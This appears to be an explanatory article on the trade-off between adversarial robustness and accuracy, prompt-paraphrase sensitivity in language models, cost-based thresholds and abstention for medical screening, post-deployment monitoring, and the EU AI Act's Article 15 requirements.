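The proof depends on the strong feature being wrong some of the time. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy. In 2020, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real photos may be closer to this second case. In CIFAR-10, any two photos from different classes differ by at least 0.21 in some pixel value, while an opponent is usually limited to changing each value by 8/255, or about 0.03. A classifier therefore exists that labels every known photo correctly and keeps each answer fixed within that limit, but this does not show that training can find one that also works on new photos.

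In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss for 186 robust models on the leaderboard. Each model's accuracy on unaltered photos was compared with that of a conventionally trained network of the same design, or of a similar design if no figure existed for the same one.

| Photos and permitted change | Models | Accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Points lost | Points lost, exact design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
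| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 |

These averages include old and weak models. On ImageNet, the mean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. Only two of the models were more accurate than the conventional network they were matched with, both by less than half a percentage point, and one of those matches was approximate. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the conventional figures come from published results with different training methods, and some robust models had extra training data. It shows that robustness has nearly always come with lower accuracy so far, but it doesn't show that this trade-off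 is unavoidable.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on what share of inputs an opponent alters. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model is 93.68% accurate on unaltered photos and 73.71% accurate on altered ones. Bunzel lists 96.0% accuracy on unaltered photos for a smaller conventional WideResNet. If the conventional network gets every altered photo wrong, the robust one makes fewer errors overall only when more than about 3% of photos are altered. For the average ImageNet model in the table, the break-even point is about 15%. If an error on an altered photo does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even point for the CIFAR-10 model falls from 3% to about 0.3%. An opponent probably alters a smaller share than that of someone's holiday photos, but may alter a far larger share of the messages a spam filter receives.

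### Ignoring changes that matter

A model can also be too insensitive to changes in its input. Suppose a smoothed classifier inspects greyscale photos of welds and labels one "no crack" with a certified radius of 1.16. If a hairline crack then darkens 40 pixels by 0.15 each, the photo changes by a distance of 0.15 × √40, or about 0.95. This is within the certified radius, so the classifier is guaranteed to keep its label and miss the crack.

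In 2018, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues called this failure excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They used networks that can run backwards, so every image has its own complete set of internal numbers. They kept the numbers that determine one image's class scores, replaced the rest with those from another image, and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second image but had exactly the same scores as the first. They blamed the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to pick the right label but doesn't require it to use all the relevant evidence.

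Defences against small input changes can make a model more likely to miss changes that matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues altered handwritten digits within the limits that robust networks were trained or certified to withstand. People read some of the altered images as different digits, but the networks kept their original answers. A test that counts only changed answers as errors would have recorded those answers as successes.

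A single fixed distance cannot separate harmless changes from important ones. A shadow may alter thousands of pixels without affecting the correct answer, while a crack that changes the answer may alter only 40. Pang, Lin and colleagues argued in 2022 that part of the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from defining robustness as a constant answer within a fixed distance, even where the correct answer changes. They proposed that a model's output should change as the true class probabilities do. That is a better goal, but a developer rarely knows those probabilities for an altered photo.

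Paired tests can detect both kinds of failure. The tester writes two edited versions of each input: a variant with the same correct answer and a near-copy with a different answer. For "Which planet is largest, Mars or Jupiter?", the variant might replace "largest" with "biggest", and the near-copy might replace it with "smallest". A model that ignores the change to "smallest" will still answer "Jupiter". The tester should count a pair as correct only if the model answers both the original and the near-copy correctly. If every near-copy reverses a yes-or-no answer, a model that ignores the edits gives the same answer to both questions in each pair, so it has an accuracy of 50% but gets no pairs right.

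In 2020, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues had experts write such near-copies for ten language datasets. Most of the near-copies had a different correct answer from the original. Models scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. Writing good near-copies takes expert work, because the edit has to be small and the new answer certain.

Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks against human judgement in a different way. For each of 1,008 images, they chose two robust networks and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" and "race car". They then adjusted the input to an image generator until each network classified the image as its own target with high confidence. Sixty people saw the images and picked one of the two labels. Each network's label matched an individual participant's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images made with that network, while the majority label of the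 other participants matched that individual's at least 85% of the time.

The two networks always preferred opposite labels, so exactly one agreed with whichever label a person chose, and their agreement with people had to average 50%. The individual figures were all near 50%, which shows that none of the four networks was much closer to people than the others. The figures for 17 other robust networks, which played no part in making the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap should be smaller on ordinary photos, because these images were designed to cause disagreement. Reznik and colleagues also cite evidence in favour of adversarial training, namely that images designed to steer robust networks can also influence human perception and monkeys' brain activity.

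### Training language models on many wordings

Developers can't follow gradients through text to find the worst paraphrase, as they can with pixels, so training for consistent answers usually starts from a collection of equivalent prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis Frederic Sadrieh submitted in July 2026, compares several ways of using such a collection. Sadrieh trained four models, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on 48 datasets, each with several human-written prompt templates. He then tested the models on 11 datasets covering other tasks.

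His main measure was how much a model's score on one question varies between templates. He left out questions that a model failed under every template, because consistent failure would otherwise count as stability. He found that no template was best for every question. On average, the gap between the best and worst template was 54% smaller when he compared the templates' average scores than when he compared their scores on a single question. Picking the template with the best average therefore can't remove most of the instability.

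Some of the methods changed only which templates the model trained on and in what order. Of these, mixing all the templates at random gave the highest accuracy on three of the four models, but it did not make individual answers much steadier. Another method, similar to *AugMix*, penalised the model for giving different output probabilities under different templates. It was the best method on Llama 3.1 8B, but it did worse than training on a single template on both Qwen models. The penalty made the Llama models more consistent on familiar tasks, but not on new ones.

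Sadrieh's own method changes how training combines the templates. Training calculates a gradient for each template, indicating how to adjust every weight. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two templates' gradients had opposite signs for 57% of the weights, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size. His method first sets the smallest 20% of each gradient's entries to zero. Then, for each weight, it checks whether the positive or negative entries have the larger total size and averages only those. If three templates' entries for a weight are +4, +3 and −1, an ordinary average gives +2, while this method gives +3.5.

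This roughly halved the variation between templates on the two smallest models. It reduced accuracy on Llama 3.2 1B but gave the highest accuracy on Qwen3 0.6B. The advantage disappeared on the two 8-billion-weight models. Sadrieh trained these with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and he suggests that gradients for those weights are harder to merge. But size and training method changed together, so we can't tell from this experiment which was responsible.

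The method also needs memory to store a separate gradient for each template, and it can make a model consistently wrong. Of the six questions on which the ordinary model's answers had varied most, the new model gave the same answer under every template for four, and at least one of those four answers was wrong.

These results depend on the scoring method. Sadrieh mainly scored how closely the words of a reply matched the reference answer. The gap between templates shrank when he instead compared the probabilities of the possible answers. Hua and colleagues, however, had found that this kind of scoring exaggerates sensitivity. Sadrieh's models had trained on the expected answer formats, which may explain the difference. With the word-matching score, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 34% to 57% of average performance, depending on the model.

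### Voting and longer reasoning

Voting doesn't require access to the model's weights. The user asks the same question in several wordings and takes the most common answer. This makes the model's usual answer more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model is right on 70% of all wordings of a question. If its results on five wordings are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time. But for a question it gets right on only 40% of wordings, the majority of five will be right 32% of the time.

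In Faghih and colleagues' tests, the majority answer on GSM8K was more accurate than the average paraphrase for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. GPT-4.1 averaged 89.7% over single wordings and reached 93.6% by majority, slightly below the 94.0% it scored on the original questions. Across all 52 combinations of model and question set, the majority answer was more accurate than the answer to the original wording in only eight and less accurate in 39.

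The original questions may be clearer than the paraphrases, or may have appeared in the models' training data. Real users don't write benchmark questions, so the gain over an average paraphrase is probably closer to what they would get. The figures may also understate the benefit of voting, because they appear to treat all wrong answers as one group. In a real vote, three matching correct answers out of seven would win if the four wrong ones all differed.

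Voting over five wordings takes five times as many model runs, plus the work of writing the paraphrases. It doesn't make the underlying model less sensitive, so the benefit lasts only while voting is used. A simple majority also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the user should average the model's probabilities over the variants, check that the averages are calibrated, and answer "yes" when the average is above 5%.

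Longer reasoning also takes more computation, and the evidence that it reduces flips is mixed. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3 with and without long written reasoning. Averaged over the four question sets, reasoning made the models more accurate and more consistent across paraphrases, though many answers still changed.

There is less evidence for newer models. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, with and without reasoning, on ten pairs of reworded moral scenarios. In both modes, Qwen3.5-397B gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did so on nine. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 matched on all ten without reasoning and on nine with it. Ten pairs are too few to detect a difference, because a model that flipped its verdict on a fifth of all such pairs would still match on at least nine of ten more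 than a third of the time. In a separate test that changed the demographics of the people in a scenario, reasoning reduced the inconsistency score from 0.30 to 0.10 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 0.20 to 0.10 for GPT-5.5.

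## From test results to a decision about deployment

A hospital that knows a model's accuracy, flip rate and error counts still has to decide whether to use the model, at what threshold and for which patients. The table gives a procedure for deciding, using invented figures for the screening programme in which 100 of 10,000 people have a disease. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Step | In the screening programme |
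|---|---|
| 1. Name the decision and who bears each error | "Yes" leads to a second scan; sick people bear the misses, healthy people the false alarms |
| 2. Agree a range of cost ratios | A miss is as bad as 15 to 30 false alarms |
| 3. Set the threshold | 5% |
| 4. Test realistic variants | Each scan at four contrast settings |
| 5. Compute the expected cost | 1,180 on average, 1,504 under the worst setting for each person |
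| 6. Add abstention | A radiologist reads scans with a probability between 2.6% and 50% |
| 7. Monitor both error rates | Follow up the alarms, and check some of the people the model cleared |

Before it sees any test results, the hospital should agree on a range for how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. Otherwise someone can pick the range in which a favoured model wins. The hospital also has to know what a "yes" leads to, since that determines how much harm a false alarm does. If one miss is as bad as 15 to 30 false alarms, the best threshold lies between 3.2% and 6.25%. The hospital picks 5%, which is the best threshold if one miss is as bad as 19 false alarms.

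Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly ask anyone who claims that a system is reliable to define what counts as a failure, state the conditions of use, and supply evidence gathered under those conditions.

### Adding up the cost over variants

The variants should come from actual use, such as the contrast settings in the hospital's clinics or the wordings its staff type. Pan and colleagues suggest paraphrases, formatting changes, timeouts and changes to connected software. They also advise concentrating tests on conditions where failures are likely or severe, which random testing may rarely reach. Results from such tests overstate the average error cost unless the tester weights each condition by how often it occurs.

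Here the hospital runs the model on each scan at four contrast settings, all equally common.

| | Right at all four | Right at two | Wrong at all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the disease | 84 | 12 | 4 |
| 9,900 people without it | 8,700 | 420 | 780 |

On average over the settings, the model misses 4 + 6 = 10 people and raises 780 + 210 = 990 false alarms, which costs 19 × 10 + 990 = 1,180. The worst-variant cost counts a person as an error if the model gets that person wrong in any setting. That gives 16 misses and 1,200 false alarms, at a cost of 1,504. Always answering "no" costs 1,900, so the model is better on both figures.

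The hospital then has to check the rest of its agreed range for how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. On average, the model beats always answering "no" if a miss is as bad as at least 11 false alarms. Under the worst variant, the break-even point is 14.3, just below the range's minimum of 15. If the range had started at 12, the model would have passed on average but failed under the worst variant.

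Nobody chooses contrast settings to cause errors, so the average is the better estimate of what the hospital will pay. The worst-variant figure is an upper limit for these four settings. The hospital should also compute the cost for each setting separately, because a clinic that always uses the worst setting would incur that setting's cost every day.

### When to pass a case to a person

With abstention, the model has a third option besides "yes" and "no". Suppose that referring a case to a radiologist costs 0.5, and that the radiologist is always right. For a patient whose probability of disease is *p*,

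*expected cost of "no" = 19p*

*expected cost of "yes" = 1 − p*

*cost of referral = 0.5*

Referral is cheaper than "no" when *p* is above 0.5 ÷ 19, or about 2.6%, and cheaper than "yes" when *p* is below 50%. In general, the model should refer a case when

*referral cost ÷ cost of a miss < p < 1 − (referral cost ÷ cost of a false alarm)*

At the 5% threshold, "yes" and "no" both have an expected cost of 0.95. If a referral had a higher cost than that, the lower limit of the referral range would be above the upper limit, so the model should never refer anyone.

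The best-known version of this rule, published by Chow in 1970, treats both errors as equally bad. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states it for two classes. If each error costs 1 and a referral costs 0.2, the model refers every case to which it gives a 20% to 80% probability of being positive.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The paper instead chooses two points on the ROC curve that meet separate limits for the two classes. The objection has less force than it seems to, because applying Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of each probability threshold a case is on. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, it makes no difference whether a case above the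 upper threshold of 80% has a true probability of 88% or 96%. In the screening programme, the model therefore has to be well calibrated near 2.6% and 50%.

A radiologist who is always right is a less realistic assumption. If the radiologist misses a share *m* of true cases and raises false alarms for a share *f* of healthy people,

*expected cost of referral = 0.5 + 19mp + f(1 − p)*

The next table shows how quickly the range of worthwhile referrals shrinks.

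| Radiologist misses | Radiologist's false alarms | Refer between |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.6% and 50% |
| 10% | 5% | 3.2% and 15.8% |
| 30% | 5% | 4.1% and 6.8% |
| 50% | 5% | Never |

The upper limit falls fastest because a patient at 40% very often has the disease. Accepting the model's "yes" for that patient never misses the disease, whereas a radiologist who does a second reading might dismiss a true alarm.

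*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) derives break-even points that include the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate, which it says existing methods often leave out. Another approach trains the model and its referral rule together, so that the model can specialise in the cases people find hard. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) cites a proof that finding the best pair of model and rule is NP-hard in general, even for linear models, so no known method is fast on every problem. It therefore studies the simpler approach of choosing two thresholds on an existing model's scores.

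An answer that changes with the contrast setting does not automatically justify a referral. In the contrast test, this happened for 432 people, of whom 12 (2.8%) had the disease. If the hospital ran every scan at all four settings, it could handle these people as a separate group.

| Policy for the 432 people | Cost |
|---|---|
| Use whichever setting the clinic has | 324 |
| Refer them to a perfect radiologist | 216 |
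| Refer them to one with 10% misses and 5% false alarms | 260 |
| Answer "no" for all of them | 228 |

If we assume the more realistic radiologist, answering "no" whenever the settings disagree has the lowest cost, because so few people in this group are ill. In a group with more disease, referring these cases or answering "yes" would cost less.

### One score for errors and flips

Running several variants of every case takes time, so it would help if a single run could identify the answers most likely to change. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images, using yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether fluid surrounds a lung. The main test used 861 questions from PadChest, a collection from a different source than the training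 images, with about five rewordings of each. A question counted as a flip if any rewording changed the answer.

The base model answered 78.7% of the PadChest questions correctly, but its answer flipped on 74%. The researchers then fine-tuned it by adjusting a small set of added weights in five of its 34 layers. They used 2,000 questions from another collection, MIMIC-CXR, and rewarded answers that were both correct and consistent. Accuracy on PadChest rose to 91.4%, and the flip rate fell to 13%.

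To find the remaining problems, they used entropy, a measure of how undecided the model is:

*entropy = −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the model's probability of "yes". Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 50%, and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0% or 100%. With only two answers, ranking cases by entropy is the same as ranking them by margin. The researchers therefore expected high-entropy answers to flip more often, and measured how strong the link was. In 82.3% of random pairs of one flipped and one stable question, the flipped question had higher entropy. The figure was about the same for LLaVA-RAD, a model with a different design.

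When the fine-tuned model answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest entropy, its error rate fell from 8.6% to 3.3% and its flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. (The 12.1% matches the paper's count that excludes rewordings which change the question, such as "Can you rule out fluid?") The model withheld about 172 answers, including roughly 51 of its 74 errors and 65 of its 104 flips, so about 39 flips remained among the answers it gave. Sadanandan and Behzadan say the withheld cases need a defined route, such as an ordinary reading without AI or a second reader.

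Measures of uncertainty that need more computation did not help on PadChest. With an error limit of 5%, the model could answer 88.5% of questions after a single run, and averaging ten runs with small random changes gave almost the same result. Averaging five separately trained copies reduced accuracy to 72.6%.

The average did so badly because the five copies varied widely on PadChest, from 52% to 92% accuracy, though they differed only in the random seed. The main result, the published 91.4%, is near the top of that range, so a hospital that repeated the training could get a much worse model. On the MIMIC-CXR questions, the copies varied less, from 77.6% to 87.2%, but the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the base model, at 80.6% against 84.7%. That test had only 196 questions, and its images overlapped with the training images.

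A language model wrote the rewordings, and clinicians individually reviewed a rewording for only 28 of the 861 questions. Interpreting the low flip rate also requires checking that the model still uses the X-ray. *PSF-Med* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, compared nine medical models with versions that received only the text and found that the consistent models often ignored the image.

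### Where the screen fails

Entropy is highest at a predicted probability of 50%, so a limit on entropy withholds predictions in a band symmetric around 50%. This is Chow's rule with equal error costs. The table compares it with the cost rule for the screening programme, assuming that the entropy limit withholds all predictions between 20% and 80% and that the radiologist is always right.

| Probability of disease | Entropy | Entropy screen | Cost rule |
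|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.06 | Answers | Answers "no" |
| 4% | 0.17 | Answers | Refers |
| 12% | 0.37 | Answers | Refers |
| 40% | 0.67 | Refers | Refers |
| 60% | 0.67 | Refers | Answers "yes" |

If rewording a question raises the model's estimate for a patient from 4% to 12%, the answer changes at a threshold of 5%, but the entropy screen treats both answers as certain and sends neither to the radiologist. The screen misses cases near the threshold and instead refers patients at 60%, who should get a second scan anyway. The cost rule sends the patient to the radiologist with either wording, so the changed answer does no harm.

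A screen for flips at a 5% threshold would have to measure how far a case is from 5%, preferably in log-odds, the scale on which the model produces its scores. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted flips across 50%, so their 82.3% does not show how well such a screen would work. The screen would also depend on calibration. The fine-tuned model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 11.1 points on average, and rescaling all its scores by one constant reduced the gap to 3.6 points. A hospital would need to check calibration separately near 5%, where an error of 3.6 points would be almost three-quarters of the threshold.

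The published results also can't show whether the screen saves money or lives, because they don't separate misses from false alarms. With costs of 1, 19 and 0.5, and a perfect reader for the withheld cases, the total for the 861 questions would be:

| | No screen | With the screen |
|---|---|---|
| If every error is a false alarm | 74 | 109 |
| If every error is a miss | 1,406 | 523 |

In the first case, the screen more than halves the error rate but raises the cost, because each of the 172 referrals costs half as much as a false alarm.

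### Monitoring misses as well as false alarms

Once the model is in use, false alarms are fairly easy to count because someone follows up each alarm, but misses are hidden among the people the model cleared. In the screening programme, the model clears 8,920 people, of whom 10 have the disease. If the hospital rechecked 500 of the cleared people at random, it would find no misses more than half the time. If recall fell from 90% to 80%, the same check would find only about one miss on average, too few to reveal the change.

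Rechecking the highest-scoring people among those the model cleared is more efficient, if the scores still rank patients well. It would not find missed cases with very low scores, so the hospital still needs to recheck a small random sample and track later diagnoses, such as the interval cancers counted in the Swedish mammography trial.

Pan and colleagues warn that incident counts mean little without a record of how much the system was used. They analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode, and calculated the rate per mile driven. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 points. But the events varied more than the simple model assumed, and allowing for this raised the standard error to 1.6 points, so the apparent improvement could easily be chance. A hospital whose false alarms come in bursts, for example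 when one scanner is faulty, could also mistake a chance fall in its false alarm rate for a real improvement.

They also recommend documenting every change to a model, prompt, policy or tool and retesting whatever it affects. A hospital can run a fixed set of cases and variants before and after an update and count new misses, new false alarms and flips. The monitoring system also has a threshold. If it reacts to every small rise in errors, staff will investigate many chance fluctuations, but if it reacts slowly, a real fault will harm more patients.

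### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires parts of this procedure for high-risk systems. These include systems for listed uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices. *Article 15* requires such systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state the accuracy levels and metrics.

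Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use them. It separately requires them to resist outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, for instance with inputs designed to cause mistakes. A model that changes its answer when a nurse rewords a question seems to fall under the first requirement, but the article does not specify a test, a flip rate or a minimum score.

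"Accuracy" also means more in the Act than the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, explain that the Commission uses the term to mean how well a system performs its intended task. Providers, the companies that develop a system and put it on the market, must justify their metrics in the technical documentation and report accuracy for the relevant groups of people. Most providers are allowed to assess their own compliance.

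These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days earlier because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | The Commission's deadline for rules limiting duties that product law already covers |
| 2 September 2027 | The Commission's deadline for guidance on monitoring plans |
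| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to the listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Older systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Other systems that were on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly. A provider that redesigned an old model to make it less sensitive could therefore bring it under the full rules.

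### Choices the law leaves open

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a provider makes four value judgements before it can call a system accurate enough. They use the example of software for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but a program that never reported melanoma could score about as well in the general population.

The provider first has to choose metrics, which means deciding how bad a missed melanoma is compared with a needless examination. It also has to set a threshold, which implies a ratio between these two harms even if the provider agrees with some philosophers that a patient's death can't be weighed against a health service's efficiency.

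The next judgement is how to balance several metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting them separately, because a combined score such as F1 doesn't show which errors the system makes. With separate figures for recall and false alarm rate, a hospital can also calculate the expected cost using its own cost ratio and prevalence, which it can't do from accuracy alone.

Providers also decide how to measure performance. A test set may contain the right proportions of women and dark-skinned patients but almost no dark-skinned women. Photos from different cameras raise the same problem. Several photos of one patient can also make the test set look larger than it is.

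Finally, the provider has to decide what result is good enough. It could require the system to match an average dermatologist or the best one, and could apply that standard overall or in every group of patients.

A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, was still in preparation in January 2026. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to describe how to choose and document metrics but to leave these judgements to providers. In its *Article 15* checklist, Fraunhofer FOKUS likewise says that a contextual assessment is needed to judge whether accuracy thresholds suit the intended use and whether robustness tests cover all relevant scenarios. This flexibility is hard to avoid in a law that covers uses as different as exams and X-rays, but it means that a provider could choose a poor metric and still document the choice thoroughly.

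### When nobody reviews the output

How well a system must perform depends on what it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that software that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should do better than the dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a family doctor may not need to. They allow exceptions, such as software that decides who sees a specialist first.

Without a reviewer to take referrals, the model has to answer the uncertain cases itself. In the screening programme, this adds up to 0.45 to the cost of each case, the difference between 0.95 and 0.5. The costs of errors may also rise, as when a gun alert goes straight to the police, so the owner has to estimate them again before setting the threshold. The worst-variant cost also deserves more weight, because nobody is there to notice when a small change in the input reverses the answer.

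If a system can take actions as well as answer questions, Pan and colleagues recommend that an independent program check each action before it takes effect, and that the system be unable to switch this program off. The response should be stronger when the possible harm is greater, ranging from extra logging to a pause, a request for human confirmation or a complete block. They count it as a success when a system stops or asks for help because its information is incomplete, though an owner who counts only finished tasks would record this as a failure.

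### Whether reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer reduces harm only by correcting the model's mistakes, but people often accept a computer's output, a tendency called automation bias. Pan and colleagues list it among the conditions that affect whether an organisation detects failures, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss them. The error rates from the Swedish mammography trial do not show how many of the software's mistakes the radiologists corrected.

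The way the model presents its answer may affect how well experts decide. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* cites work by Straitouri and colleagues in which experts did better when the system gave them a short list of plausible answers to choose from. A yes-or-no question has no such list, so the result may not apply to screening.

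An owner can measure how much review helps by mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's normal work, including some that the model gets wrong. In an invented test of 1,000 cases, the model raises 40 false alarms and misses 10 people. The reviewer dismisses 20 of the false alarms, corrects none of the misses, and wrongly dismisses five true alarms. Accuracy rises from 95% to 96.5%. But if a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs 19, the total cost rises from 230 to 305, because the five new misses add more than the 20 dismissed false alarms save.

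The reviewer's rate of agreement with the model is a poor substitute for this test. If the model is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it in 95% of cases, and one who approves everything without looking agrees in 100%. Only the model's errors clearly distinguish these two reviewers, and in ordinary work those errors are too few, and too often unrecognised, to judge a reviewer by.
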